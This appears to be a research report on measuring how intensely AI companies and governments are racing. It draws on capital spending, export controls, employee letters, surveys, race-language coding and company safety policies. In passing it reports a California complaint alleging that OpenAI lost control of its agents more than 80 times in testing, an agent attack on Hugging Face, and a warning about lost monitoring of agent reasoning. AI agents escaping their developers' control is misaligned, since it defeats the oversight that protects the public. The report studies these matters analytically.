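The table gives almost no evidence that the companies reacted to one another, even though its last two columns happen to fall exactly on a straight line. Each extra $3 billion in rivals' earlier revisions goes with an extra $1 billion in the company's own later revision, so k is 0.33. But Amazon and Alphabet changed nothing, Meta only raised the bottom of its range, and Microsoft cut its plan because of late deliveries. Microsoft's January figure is also only Fitzgerald's estimate, and if the true figure was $150 billion, k rises to 0.57.

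By October, companies also had little time left to change their spending for the year. A company that wanted to respond to a rival would have adjusted its plans for 2027, which Amazon and Alphabet had so far described only in phrases such as "meaningfully more", without giving figures.

Companies that raise their spending plans in the same period may be matching one another or responding to a common shock. Between January and July, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each raised their plans by 10 or 11 per cent. If chips had become 10 per cent more expensive, all three would have needed about that much more money to buy what they had already planned. A new generation of chips or a general rise in demand could also have affected all three. An analyst could control for common shocks by adding a term for each quarter, but that term would also absorb the effect of a race in which all the companies reacted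 to each other at once.

Shared suppliers can make companies appear to react to each other when they aren't, but they can also hide a real reaction. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that most of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, mainly by TSMC, and that it competes with larger rivals for computing power. If TSMC's factories are full and Amazon orders more chips, Meta may get fewer. Meta's spending could then fall as Amazon's rises, and k would look negative even if Meta was desperate to keep up.

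Shareholdings between the companies also make the estimate less reliable. Amazon and Google each hold more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares at its offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). When Anthropic grows, Google may build more because Anthropic has ordered more capacity, and the equation would count this as a response to a competitor. But cloud companies that increasingly regard Anthropic as a competitor have refused to supply all the capacity it wants, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* reports from the draft prospectus. Such a refusal by Google would lower its sales to Anthropic, so stronger rivalry could reduce capex.

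A sample of only four or five companies makes all these problems worse. Three years of quarterly plans from four companies give 48 revisions, but if common shocks drive most of them, there are closer to 12 independent events, and one unusual decision at Microsoft can determine the result.

As with arms races, a shock to only one developer would do more to show whether developers react to each other than extra quarters of data would. Anthropic's share offering of November 2026, together with a private placement, raised $107.3 billion, part of it for existing shareholders. If OpenAI and Meta raised their spending plans for 2027 soon afterwards without an unexpected change in their own sales, that would suggest that they were reacting to Anthropic. This test is flawed, however, because Anthropic had first filed for the offering in June, which gave rivals months to respond in advance, and because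 Alphabet and Microsoft were among the buyers in the private placement.

### Public money and export controls

Government spending on computing is harder to interpret as a sign of racing than company spending, because states subsidise industries for many reasons. The American CHIPS and Science Act set aside $39 billion for chip factories in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, so the present contest over language models can't have prompted it. China's national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The last round, the first since the United States imposed broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, was a larger increase than the one before. That fits a reaction to the controls, but three rounds are too few to show whether the increase departed from an existing trend.

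Public budgets also leave out most of the effort. China's third round totals about $48 billion, to be invested over several years, and Amazon alone spent more than that on capital spending in the third quarter of 2026.

Export controls are better evidence of rivalry than subsidies are. A government with no foreign rival might still subsidize chip factories to create jobs, but it would have little reason to stop its own companies from selling to one particular country. However, the controls mainly aim to slow the other country down, so they don't show that the government imposing them is moving faster or taking less care itself. A government could also impose them solely because it fears what a foreign army might do with the chips, even if neither country is trying to build the most capable AI first.

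The controls distort other indicators too. American rules ban the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but do not stop those companies from using such chips remotely, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Capacity that a Chinese developer rents abroad is counted in the host country, so a count of data centres in China would understate the developer's effort. If Washington tightened the rules, measured Chinese spending on advanced chips could fall even as the contest became more hostile.

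### How spending could affect care later

Large spending commitments can make it more expensive for a developer to be cautious, although capital spending doesn't measure how cautious it is. Anthropic has $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year to September 2027, or about $17.7 billion a quarter. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion. If it delayed a model by three months for more testing, it would lose sales but still have to pay most of its suppliers, whatever its rivals did.

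Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover almost two years of payments at that rate, so the pressure is not immediate. A delay would put much more financial strain on a developer with the same commitments and little cash. Analysts who want an early warning could therefore compare each developer's fixed payments over the next year with its cash and revenue, and check whether developers with less money to spare also test their models for less time.

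## Insider testimony, employee letters and expert surveys

Financial accounts and release dates show what a company did, but seldom why. People who work there may know why, because they can see things outsiders don't, such as a launch date moved after a competitor's announcement, a planned test dropped from the schedule, or a manager overruling a colleague who wanted to wait.

An employee's account helps most when it describes a particular decision, dates it and reports the reason people gave at the time. Sources came close to this in 2025 when they told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut testing to keep up with rivals. Most public statements by insiders are more general and mix what the speaker saw with conclusions an outsider could also have reached.

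### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", that his team had been "struggling for compute", and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. Leike experienced the shortage and the disagreements firsthand. Fortune's report that OpenAI had refused the team's requests for chips supports his account, although its sources knew the same team and may not be independent of him. His explanation that products had come first is an inference, and it doesn't mention rivals. Altman replied on X that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

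The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". Six of them stayed anonymous, The Hill reported. The signatories wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies themselves, which employees know first-hand. They also wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight (quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*), but anyone can infer that from how the companies make money.

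South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported that the signatories asked for protection from retaliation. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The letter described no shortened test or hurried launch, so it is better evidence of why detailed testimony is scarce than of how hard anyone was racing.

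### Pacing the Frontier

In a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government on 28 July 2026 to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

In one sentence of the employees' open letter, the signatories address racing directly, writing that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints the text). More than a thousand insiders have therefore endorsed the claim that the pressure exists. They did not estimate its strength or describe anything it had made their companies do, and some may have found the argument convincing without having witnessed any effect.

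The number of signatures can't show how many employees disagree with their employer, because the companies supported the letter too. Dario Amodei signed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI put the need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

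The companies' support may make the letter stronger as an admission. When the head of a company signs a statement that competition discourages it from slowing down alone, he concedes a point critics would otherwise have to prove. Courts and historians give extra weight to statements that damage the person who makes them. But this letter only partly damages the companies, because it also excuses them for carrying on, and a joint limit might protect the leaders from newcomers. The letter therefore deserves more weight than a company's praise of its own caution, but less than an admission that could only harm the company.

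By October the number of signatories had reached 1,386. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier developers, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Her guess implies roughly 13,900 to 17,300 employees, including sales staff and lawyers who would seldom know whether a safety test had been cut. The share of research staff who signed would be more useful, but nobody has published the numbers needed to calculate it.

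People add their names to a petition far more often than they remove them, so the rise from 1,134 to 1,386 signatures does not show that opinion shifted. Analysts also cannot count everyone who did not sign as a dissenter. An employee might have refused because he saw no race, feared for his job, or distrusted the American government.

Anonymous signatures might reveal some of that fear. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on launch day, includes 267 anonymous signatories, or 24 per cent, compared with 46 per cent of the 13 people who signed "Right to Warn". But the "Right to Warn" group is too small for a reliable comparison, and the companies' support made the later letter safer to sign.

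### Two departures from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon had spent three years helping to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, when he resigned in September 2026. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt locked in a race, because they thought no rival would act as responsibly. Coxon knew these colleagues, but he was interpreting their motives. His firsthand testimony, reported in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, is that he heard executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they toned down for the press.

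Coxon's most useful remarks for measuring race intensity appeared in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it might, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He came closer to describing something he had observed when he said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead. However, he had been at Anthropic for only four months and specialized in pretraining, the first and most computationally demanding stage of building a model, so he might not have heard if a safety test had been shortened.

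Two current Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. That confirms that insiders fear the technology, but they could fear it just as much at a company with no competitors. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said, speaking for himself, that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

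The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that neither company immediately answered a request for comment. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Anthropic later said the industry should adopt a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate the pace of its releases.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. He reports that many safety researchers he knows feel their companies are trapped in a race. To show that competition made a safety budget too small, he would also need to know how large it would have been without rivals. He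 cites no specific budget, test or date. Anthropic's call for joint pacing fits his account, though, since a company that could slow down alone without losing ground would have less need for an agreement.

In the post, Benton demands independent evaluation. He was about to join METR, which gains if the public demands it too, but he may equally have chosen METR because he already held that view.

### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

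Employees who own shares lose money if their warnings lower the company's value. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, a forum post about a job change, argued that people who judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose large sums if they conclude it isn't. Some critics have accepted the loss. Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up his OpenAI equity in 2024 to be free to criticise the company, and Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. These sacrifices are good evidence that the two men were sincere, but not that they were right. Coxon still had shares in OpenAI, which might give him a motive to criticise Anthropic, but he was at least as harsh about OpenAI.

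Contracts also limit what people say. Until May 2024, OpenAI staff who left without promising never to criticise the company risked losing vested shares. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critic's allegation, citing former employees, that Anthropic also used explicit gag clauses. Even without such clauses, employees may be free to say that companies are racing but not that a test meant to take two weeks took four days. Public letters could therefore be vague even if their signatories had seen many specific cases.

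Hiring also affects testimony. According to Axios' *Scoop* (24 August 2026), Anthropic asks job candidates whether they would put its mission above its share price. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned AI for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. A company that selects people this way will probably employ more people who are willing to voice concerns publicly than an equally careless company that doesn't. The number of critics at each company is therefore a poor guide to which one is racing harder.

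### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the only reason for firing him. He believed the real reason was his warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor how its agents reason.

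OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns. It said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they described in their open letter. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers disputed OpenAI's explanation, and OpenAI said it generally kept individual cases private, so outsiders have little basis for deciding who is right.

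Even if the researchers are right, the dismissals don't show that OpenAI was racing, because companies also punish critics out of embarrassment or a wish for control. But the dismissals do make later testimony harder to interpret. The three researchers warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Suppose 20 employees see a test cut short in spring and 5 of them tell someone outside the company. If 40 see one in autumn but only 2 dare to mention it, reports fall by 60 per cent even though the number of witnesses has doubled.

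Employees' silence could also hinder evaluators working inside a company. They can read documents without help, but they often need an employee to tell them which ones matter.

### California's lawsuit and the value of documents

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and its safety practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak to contain its models. The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated the main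 accusation in his newsletter.

Before the suit, OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on its agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI thereby acknowledged that the attack was serious, but did not accept California's explanation for it.

California's claims are unproven allegations, made "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a party believes but doesn't know at first hand. A court may reject them, or the two sides may settle before it rules. Even if California proved that OpenAI put growth first, that wouldn't show whether growth meant beating Google or simply selling more.

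California also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The total alone shows nothing about racing, but with the date of each incident, an analyst could check whether incidents were more common in the weeks after a rival's launch.

Internal documents would be useful mainly because they may contain dates like these. People usually write schedules and emails before they know a dispute is coming, so they have less reason to shape them for the public. Such documents can also show the thinking of managers who would never sign an open letter.

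Suppose a company's plan dated 1 November allows four weeks of testing before a release on 1 December. A rival launches on 5 November. The next day, the company writes a new plan with two weeks of testing and a release on 17 November, and an email cites the rival's launch as the reason. The two plans and the email would show that the launch brought the release forward by 14 days and halved the testing. They might still understate race intensity, since the company may have originally allowed only four weeks because it expected a rival to launch.

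Court documents have biases too. Each side quotes the passages that help it, the law protects much of what lawyers and clients write to each other, and a settlement can keep the rest out of public view. Staff who expect lawsuits also write less down. California alleges that OpenAI has so far answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If the state gets fuller records, historians would learn most from complete sequences of plans, because a single damning email may not reflect what the company decided.

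### What 272 experts judged

Researchers can also put the same questions to many people at once. The 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Its 272 experts went through three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, they divided probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

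The panel gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49, tied with dangerous AI capabilities at the top of the list. An expert who gave 15 per cent to level 5, 35 per cent each to levels 4 and 3, and 15 per cent to level 2 would have an average of 3.5. The two risks differed more in the chance of catastrophe, which the panel put at 16.6 per cent for competitive dynamics and 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

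These figures assume that governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. When the experts assumed practical countermeasures, five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent, but competitive dynamics was not one of them. The experts seem to have thought its worst effects were easier to reduce than those of dangerous capabilities or cyberattacks.

The study measures how much harm experts expect from competition, which is different from how intense the competition is. An expert might think companies are racing only mildly but that even a small loss of care could be disastrous, while another might see a fierce race and expect little harm. The experts also had to attribute harms with several causes. If a company skips a test because of a rival and its model then helps someone make a weapon, the harm could count under competition, capabilities or weapons.

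Agreement in a Delphi study is also weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who never saw each other's answers. The method corrects misunderstandings, but the 272 experts' answers are not independent because they have read the same arguments. A single study can't show a trend either, although its organisers could repeat it with the same definitions.

### A repeated survey of laboratory staff

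A regular anonymous survey of AI company employees could track how hard the companies are racing over time. Chan and colleagues propose asking staff how AI affects their work. Questions about cutting corners would be more sensitive, so an outside body that employees trust would need to run the survey and keep individual answers from their employers.

Each quarter, the survey could ask employees whether they know of a safety test that their company shortened or dropped in the past three months, and whether anyone gave a competitor as the reason. To measure the missing baseline directly, it could also ask how much later their next model would come out if the closest rival stopped work for six months. Employees may estimate this delay poorly, but a change in their usual answer from two weeks to six weeks would still be informative.

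A survey repeated to measure racing has to keep the same wording. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, which Nolan describes, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 per cent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI, even though that is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. If the wording changed between quarters, a similar difference in the answers could look like a more intense race.

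Suppose 400 employees answer each quarter, and the share who know of a shortened test rises from 12 to 18 per cent. If their answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 60. With 100 respondents, it would do so nearly one time in four. But answers aren't independent when 30 people know of the same shortened test, and counting each answer as a separate case would repeat Wallace's mistake of splitting one war into many. The survey should therefore ask for the team and approximate date, so that reports of the same test can be grouped.

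Low response can matter even more. If 60 per cent of staff reply and 15 per cent of those know of a shortened test, the true share of all staff who know of one could be from 9 per cent, if no non-respondents do, to 49 per cent, if all of them do.

A coin toss could reassure people who are afraid to answer. Each employee tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, whatever the truth is, and answers honestly if it lands tails. No one can then tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin. If 56 per cent of all answers are "yes", about 50 points come from the coin and the other 6 come from the half who answered honestly, so the true share is about 12 per cent. This survey would need about nine times as many respondents to be as precise as a direct survey that everyone answered honestly, which may be more than a single company employs.

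Staff turnover can produce a false trend. If 20 of 100 employees know of shortened tests and 10 of those 20 resign over it, the share who know falls from 20 per cent to 11 per cent of the remaining 90, although the company has not become more careful. The organisers could correct for this by surveying people for a year after they leave, and by reporting separately on employees who took part in both quarters being compared.

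## Race language in government documents and company policies

Employees may be afraid to describe what they have seen, but politicians and executives often talk about the AI race, and anyone can count the mentions. Counting takes little work, is easy to repeat and can cover many years. The counts are harder to interpret, because people call something a race for many reasons, including to get money. A few company policies are more informative, because they state what the company may do if a rival is careless.

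### Turning words into numbers

To measure race language, an analyst chooses a set of documents and writes a rule for what counts as a mention of a race. Coders, either human or software, then apply the rule to each document. At least two of them should code some of the same documents separately, to check that they apply the rule the same way. The analyst then divides the number of mentions by the number of documents or words, because a larger body of text tends to contain more mentions.

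*Mainframes*, a 2020 CSET report by Andrew Imbrie and colleagues, studied more than 4,000 English-language articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, published between 2012 and 2019. It looked for descriptions of AI development as a race between two or more actors, such as governments or companies. These included "arms race" and "Sputnik moment", but also "battle for talent".

*RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021) used articles supplied by CSET to train software to find this language, and published the results of the human coding. The coding rule was broad enough to include "China is outpacing other countries in the development of 5G today", because one country was gaining on others. It excluded a sentence about a company "besieged" by an American campaign against its equipment, because only one side was acting. The table also includes articles from LexisNexis, a news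 database.

| Source | Articles mentioning AI | With race language | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 3,496 | 249 | 7.1% |
| Defense One | 537 | 43 | 8.0% |
| Foreign Affairs | 55 | 1 | 1.8% |
| LexisNexis | 9,984 | 649 | 6.5% |

Two people independently coded a tenth of the documents and agreed on 97 per cent of them. Because race language is rare, coders can agree most of the time just by marking it absent. If two coders ignored the text and each marked 6.7 per cent of articles at random, the overall share in the table, they would still agree on 87.5 per cent. The actual agreement was about three quarters of the way from that figure to 100 per cent, which is good but not excellent.

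The coders had 87 per cent agreement on which paragraphs contained race language. About 7 per cent of the paragraphs in the relevant articles contained it, so coders marking paragraphs at random at that rate would also agree about 87 per cent of the time. If the published figure is a simple percentage of all those paragraphs, the coders did no better than chance. Ghosh and Loustaunau don't explain how they calculated it, so the true agreement may have been better.

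*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) replaced the human coders with a word list to search 7.9 million articles. An article counted if it mentioned AI within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "rivalry" or "competition". This rule would miss "AI has set off a worldwide arms race", where the gap is 25 characters, but would count "an AI competition for students". The search found race language 1,702 times in 125,567 articles about AI, or about 1.4 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent in the hand-coded LexisNexis articles. The two sets of articles differ, but the narrower rule probably explains much of the lower rate.

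Imbrie and colleagues also searched for three other themes, such as killer robots and job losses, and found at least one of the four in 3,207 articles. To see what the lists had missed, they read 250 of the 122,360 remaining articles and found six (2.4 per cent) that they should have counted. At that rate, the lists may have missed about 2,900 articles, nearly as many as they found. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 1,100 to 6,300.

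By 2020, the share of AI articles with race language had been roughly level for several years, after a peak in 2015. A search using the list found 728 such uses that year, 43 per cent of the nine-year total, but newspapers and press agencies were also publishing far more about AI.

That peak is a reason to doubt the measure. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to China to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The share of race language had peaked two years earlier. This may be partly because the coding combined rivalry between states with ordinary business competition. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, accounted for 380 of the 1,702 uses.

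The purpose of race language also matters. CSET's 2020 report sorted articles by whether they used the idea of a race to urge a change, to explain the world or to criticise the idea itself. Most used it to explain the world. An essay arguing that there is no AI race would score very highly on a simple count of race language, so an analyst measuring racing should at least separate calls to action from criticism.

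### Official documents in two languages

Official texts are more direct evidence about governments than newspapers are, but researchers have mostly coded them for purposes other than measuring race language. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) codes 44 American and Chinese government and company documents for the risks they mention and the governance approaches they propose. In *International AI Narratives Research*, Stone (2024) found that images of races and wars were among the four that dominated 300,000 words by politicians, officials, industry and others, but his texts came only from the EU, Britain and the United States.

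*MDAF* (2026) describes an automated method for coding the China policies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. After 2017, the texts increasingly described economic issues in terms of threat and competition. The study isn't specific to AI, but it shows a problem with comparing countries. National leaders and the central government produced 81.2 per cent of the Australian texts, a much higher proportion than in the other countries. If leaders use more dramatic language than ministries, a country can seem more hostile merely because more of its texts come from leaders.

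The table shows short quotations about AI, coded with simple questions. The first is close to CSET's rule. The last is whether the speaker wants more speed or accepts less care because of the contest, which is much closer to the meaning of a race.

| Text | Quotation | Describes a contest? | Names a rival? | More speed or less care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "in a race to achieve global dominance" | Yes | No | No |
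| Donald Trump, September 2026 | "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" | Yes | No | No |
| Donald Trump, September 2026 | "We are leading China, and all others" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pete Hegseth, US defence secretary | "speed wins" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Xi Jinping, October 2018 | "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies" | Unclear | No | No |
| China's Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" | No | No | No |

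All four American quotations describe a contest, but only Hegseth's meets the stricter test. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him as adding that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wrote this when ordering the armed forces to put AI into various military systems.

Coding one sentence at a time can also hide a link that is obvious to a reader, so the unit of coding can matter as much as the rule. The Action Plan opens with the race for dominance and later calls for cutting "red tape", so the whole document would get a "yes" in the last column, although its first sentence doesn't.

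The coding of Chinese documents depends heavily on translation. Xi's phrase "high ground", as reported in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), suggests an army taking a hill from an enemy. If a translator had chosen "a leading position", fewer coders would have seen a contest. According to Transformer, the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a finish line. Counts of "AGI" in English translations could therefore vary by translator. Bilingual coders working on the originals would avoid this problem, but they would still have to agree on which Chinese metaphors imply a rival.

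The six quotations can't show how the two governments usually talk, because scholars and journalists picked most of them for being striking. A fair comparison would use every national AI policy of the same kind from both countries over the same years, and would adjust for length. For example, Transformer reports that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan. Thirty mentions would be 5 per thousand words in a 6,000-word text, but only 1 per thousand in a 30,000-word text.

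### Whether the words report a race or create one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, treated talk of a race as a danger separate from an actual race, because the talk can help start one. They also accepted that this talk reflected real changes, including companies' competition for scarce researchers and China's ambition to lead.

Arbel and Tokson describe how race language could become self-fulfilling. One government says it is in a race and invests more. Its rival takes this as a sign of hostile intent and invests more too, which the first government then treats as proof that it was right. In the missile gap, an overestimate of Soviet strength had a similar effect on American spending. In an AI race, the alarming information about a government would come from its own statements.

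There is one small piece of evidence that the US government's race language may make the Chinese government less cautious about AI. At a conference in Shanghai in summer 2025, a Chinese participant remarked that the opening line of the new US Action Plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Transformer attributes this account to Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was there, so it is one person's impression, reported secondhand.

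Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He does think American companies are racing each other to AGI, and titled another piece *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

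An article in *Transformer* supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view with evidence from Chinese policy. The government's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread the technology through industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government also hasn't made a concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would need. The lack of such an effort is much stronger evidence than the plan's wording, because a government could leave a secret project out of its plans more easily than it could hide the chips. However, the article isn't independent confirmation, since its author co-wrote the paper it is based on with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

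Other writers think race language describes a real rivalry. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, thinks officials in Washington are right to worry about the military and economic effects of losing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Beijing uses every tool of state power to give its companies an advantage.

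Much of this disagreement is about what the race is for. China could be competing hard for markets, military uses and technical standards without trying to reach AGI first, so Ó hÉigeartaigh and the National Institute for Public Policy could both be largely right. Graylin takes roughly this position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepting that the competition is real but questioning whether the first to reach AGI would have a permanent advantage.

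Either kind of competition is a race in the stricter sense only if it changes how fast or how carefully a government acts. A Chinese ministry might introduce AI into hospitals quickly because American hospitals have it, or only because China's population is ageing. Public plans seldom show which reason applies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from public messages because they have no access to its internal debates.

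### Race language as a sales pitch

People also use race language because it is persuasive. Sacks told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

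A claim can be true even if the speaker has a motive to exaggerate, and some of these speakers surely believed what they said. In January 2025, when Joe Biden's government was about to leave office and had no more budgets to win, Axios reported that his senior officials had been much blunter in private. They described every move as calculated to keep China from getting ahead. This suggests their concern was sincere, although departing officials also want to justify what they did.

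The timing of a decision can show when a rival is only an excuse for it. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke it. R1 may have been a good argument for the decision, but it can hardly have caused it. An analyst who coded only Sacks's statement would wrongly record the decision as a reaction to R1.

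Race language has also accompanied opposite policies. Biden officials used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China. Trump officials used it to argue for selling American technology as widely as possible, and Nvidia, which makes the chips, said that America "wins" by sharing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. Because the same language has been used to support both restricting and selling, we can't tell from how often a government uses it which policy it will choose, let alone how much caution it will give up.

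### Policies that depend on rivals

Companies' safety policies deserve more weight than speeches, because they describe what a company will do in a particular situation. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

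Britain's old rule of matching the next two navies was a reaction coefficient written down as policy, and OpenAI's clause is a looser version. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI normally required 8, and a rival released a dangerous model with 3. If the clause's other conditions were met, OpenAI could lower its requirement to anything above 3. The clause therefore limits OpenAI's reaction without determining its size, since OpenAI could also stay at 8.

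OpenAI may have a reason for the clause other than commercial pressure. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm and still inconvenience honest users. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards for this reason, it would still be taking less care because of a rival, which counts as racing, but not because it feared losing customers. One test of the motive is whether OpenAI would make the same adjustment if a university had released the dangerous model for free and had no plans to sell anything.

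Other developers have written similar conditions into their policies. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent measures. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

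Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy weakened its promise to pause development. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader's care also depends on its lead in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In June, Anthropic's best model was slightly behind OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index, so by that measure the company did not have the lead it would need to pause.

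The new policy is good evidence that Anthropic's willingness to stop depends on its rivals, but weaker evidence that rivalry had recently become more intense. Anthropic made its original promise in 2023, when no model was close to the danger that would have triggered it, so the promise was easy to keep. As models approached that danger, keeping it would have become hard even for a company with no competitors. Anthropic cited its rivals as the reason for the change, but part of the reason may be that the promise had become harder to keep.

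Anthropic's prospectus also has legal consequences, but companies list every risk they can think of in such documents because they fear being sued over an omission. Competition is among the most common risks listed, and even a bakery chain would include it. General warnings about competition are therefore almost useless for measuring race intensity.

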